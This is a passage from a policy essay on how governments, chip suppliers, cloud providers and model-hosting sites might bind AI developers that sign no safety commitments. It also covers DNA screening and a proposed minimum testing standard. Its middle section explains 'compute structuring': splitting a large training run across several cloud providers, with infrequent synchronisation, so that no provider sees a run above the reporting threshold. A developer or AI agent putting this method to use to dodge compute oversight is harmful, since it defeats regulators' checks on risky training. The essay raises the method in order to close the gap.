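Governments can also regulate the companies that developers depend on. Few firms make advanced chips, rent out large numbers of them or run popular websites for downloading models. A rule for these firms could affect even developers that were unknown when it was written.

The United States already uses chip suppliers to limit Chinese developers. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it announced new controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the controls among several possible tests of the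 improvement in relations.

These controls show that a duty on suppliers can affect companies that would never sign a safety pledge. But they treat a Chinese developer that tests its models thoroughly the same as one that tests nothing, so they give neither a reason to test more. Belfield's proposal to make access to chips depend on oversight would give both a reason, for example if Washington offered access in return for outside testing. Washington is unlikely to make that offer under present policy, because it would give up some of the lead that the controls are meant to protect.

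Cloud providers could check who rents large amounts of computing power and what for. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) explains how a developer could avoid such checks. In data-parallel training, several copies of a model each learn from a different part of the data and regularly combine what they have learned. The copies used to have to be in one place because they needed very fast connections. Newer methods let them exchange data far less often, in some cases 500 times less often.

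Suppose a developer plans a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and divides it equally among four cloud providers. Each provider sees 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, and has no reason to report it. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. The students who ordered the 1918 virus exploited the same weakness by spreading their orders among many sellers. The remedy in both cases would require suppliers to share information about their customers.

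Traffic between the sites might reveal the arrangement, but it can be infrequent. When the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet, its sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues think a developer could make the pattern even harder to recognise. They say work on customer checks and workload monitoring isn't advancing fast enough to deal with this.

They distinguish this from decentralised training, in which many people contribute chips and no central organisation is in charge. There might be no responsible person whom a regulator could order to stop. By 2025, such projects had trained models with about 10 billion parameters, which performed worse than ordinary models of that size. No project had yet removed every central point of control. Decentralised training is worth watching, but these results don't show that it has made chip rules useless.

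Kryś and colleagues expect computing power to stay important. The new methods let a developer use chips in more places, but they don't reduce the number it needs, and the largest companies can adopt any improvement that works. Chip and cloud rules will therefore still constrain developers near the frontier more than those behind it. A rule strict enough to cover every customer with about two thousand chips, the number DeepSeek used for V3, would also cover many companies that use their chips for something else.

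Running a model for many users also takes a lot of chips, so cloud providers could refuse to host open-weight models that fail a safety test. This would make large-scale misuse harder, but it would do much less to stop a single attacker, who needs few chips and, as AISI's simulated network attack showed, little money.

Websites that distribute models are another possible checkpoint. A site such as Hugging Face could require results from tests run without guardrails before accepting a powerful new model. It could apply the same rule to people who upload modified versions, who aren't bound by the original developer's promises. Copies would still circulate after a site removed a model, and a developer could host the files on its own server. But a developer that did so would lose visibility and convenience, which matter to a newcomer looking for users. The rule would be most effective if the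 main American and Chinese sites adopted it together, since otherwise developers could move to whichever site required less.

### Using the lag to prepare

Some defences work whichever model an attacker uses. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in frontier models and its wide availability. She wants governments to use this time to make society more resilient instead of trying to prevent the capability from ever spreading widely. Kryś and colleagues support her call for more research on resilience.

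DNA screening is a defence of this kind. A person with a dangerous design from any AI model still has to obtain the DNA, so reliable screening would help even if the model's developer had made no promises. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined American DNA makers in a letter asking for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies gave up little by asking, since the rules would bind another industry. But their request makes sense, because their own promises cannot control models that others publish.

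The time available to build defences may be far too short. President Trump ordered a new DNA screening policy in May 2025 and gave officials 90 days to produce it. They published it 15 months after that deadline, and it will take full effect in October 2027, about 29 months after the order. Chinese models trail American ones by about six and a half months on average. If the government had started only when a frontier model became dangerous and worked at the same pace, a Chinese equivalent would have been available for almost two years before the policy took full effect.

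Defenders gain more from starting earlier than from slightly slowing the followers. If a developer warned the government six months before its model was likely to reach a danger threshold, defenders would have 12.5 months instead of 6.5. The Seoul commitments already call for companies to monitor how close their models are to such thresholds, so the commitments could provide this warning even if they did nothing to restrain newcomers. The extra time is especially useful to defenders of software, who can repair many flaws in weeks.

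Preparation is the only route that works when a new developer refuses all the others, because it doesn't need that developer's consent. But the developer can still publish whatever it likes, so if a defence is late or fails, nothing else stops someone from misusing the model.

### Duties at the frontier and a minimum for everyone

The routes differ most in whether a newcomer has to agree.

| Route | Whom it reaches | Who checks | Why a newcomer would comply |
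|---|---|---|---|
| More Seoul signatures | Companies that volunteer | Mostly the companies themselves | Recognition from outside the United States |
| Mutual recognition | Most large developers in China and the West | Testing institutes at home | One set of tests for several markets |
| Agreement between governments | Developers that either government can regulate | Governments | Its own government requires it |
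| Outside testing | Any developer with open weights | Institutes and researchers | Its consent isn't necessary |
| Duties on suppliers and hosts | Developers that need their chips, servers or websites | Suppliers, under a regulator | It would otherwise lose access |
| Preparing defences | Attackers, whichever model they use | The organisations that run the defences | Its consent isn't necessary |

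Some duties make sense only for the companies in the lead. They meet new dangers first, so they can warn governments, develop tests and lend their models to defenders before others catch up. A follower would add little by repeating this work. It can use the leaders' tests without paying for them, and this free riding is welcome because a test that ten developers use protects people better than one that four use. The group that owes these duties should change as the frontier moves. Voluntary commitments and the White House accord suit this group fairly well, since its members are few, rich and easy to find.

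A minimum standard should apply to any developer whose model passes a fixed level of danger, however far the developer is behind the leaders. Before publishing weights, the developer would test the model without guardrails, let an outside group repeat the most important tests, and withhold the model if it crossed a shared red line. In the earlier example, where models become dangerous at 53 points, DeepSeek's 55-point model would have to meet this standard whatever its rivals had released. In the other example, where ten developers pass the leader's January level within a year, the standard would cover all ten, while the frontier duties would apply to about four.

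Developers beyond the first few must be able to afford to meet the minimum standard. Shared tests help with this, and mutual recognition would too. The standard must also be set by someone who can withhold something developers want. Home governments can do this for companies that sell to the public, and hosting sites can do it for open weights. Chinese registration rules and the EU's AI Act already bind companies that have signed no safety commitments, but the Chinese rules mostly test for other dangers, and the AI Act relies heavily on training compute to identify risky models. Both would need to add direct tests for severe risks.

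Agreeing on where to set the red line will be harder than agreeing to have one. The United States and China might start with AI agents that break into computer systems without being told to, since both governments already worry about them and have to define such an incident for their warning channel. Defenders may later make a capability less dangerous, and the red line could then be raised, but a public body should decide that after examining the defences. If the red line rises automatically whenever someone publishes a stronger model, the least careful developer will again decide what everyone else may release.
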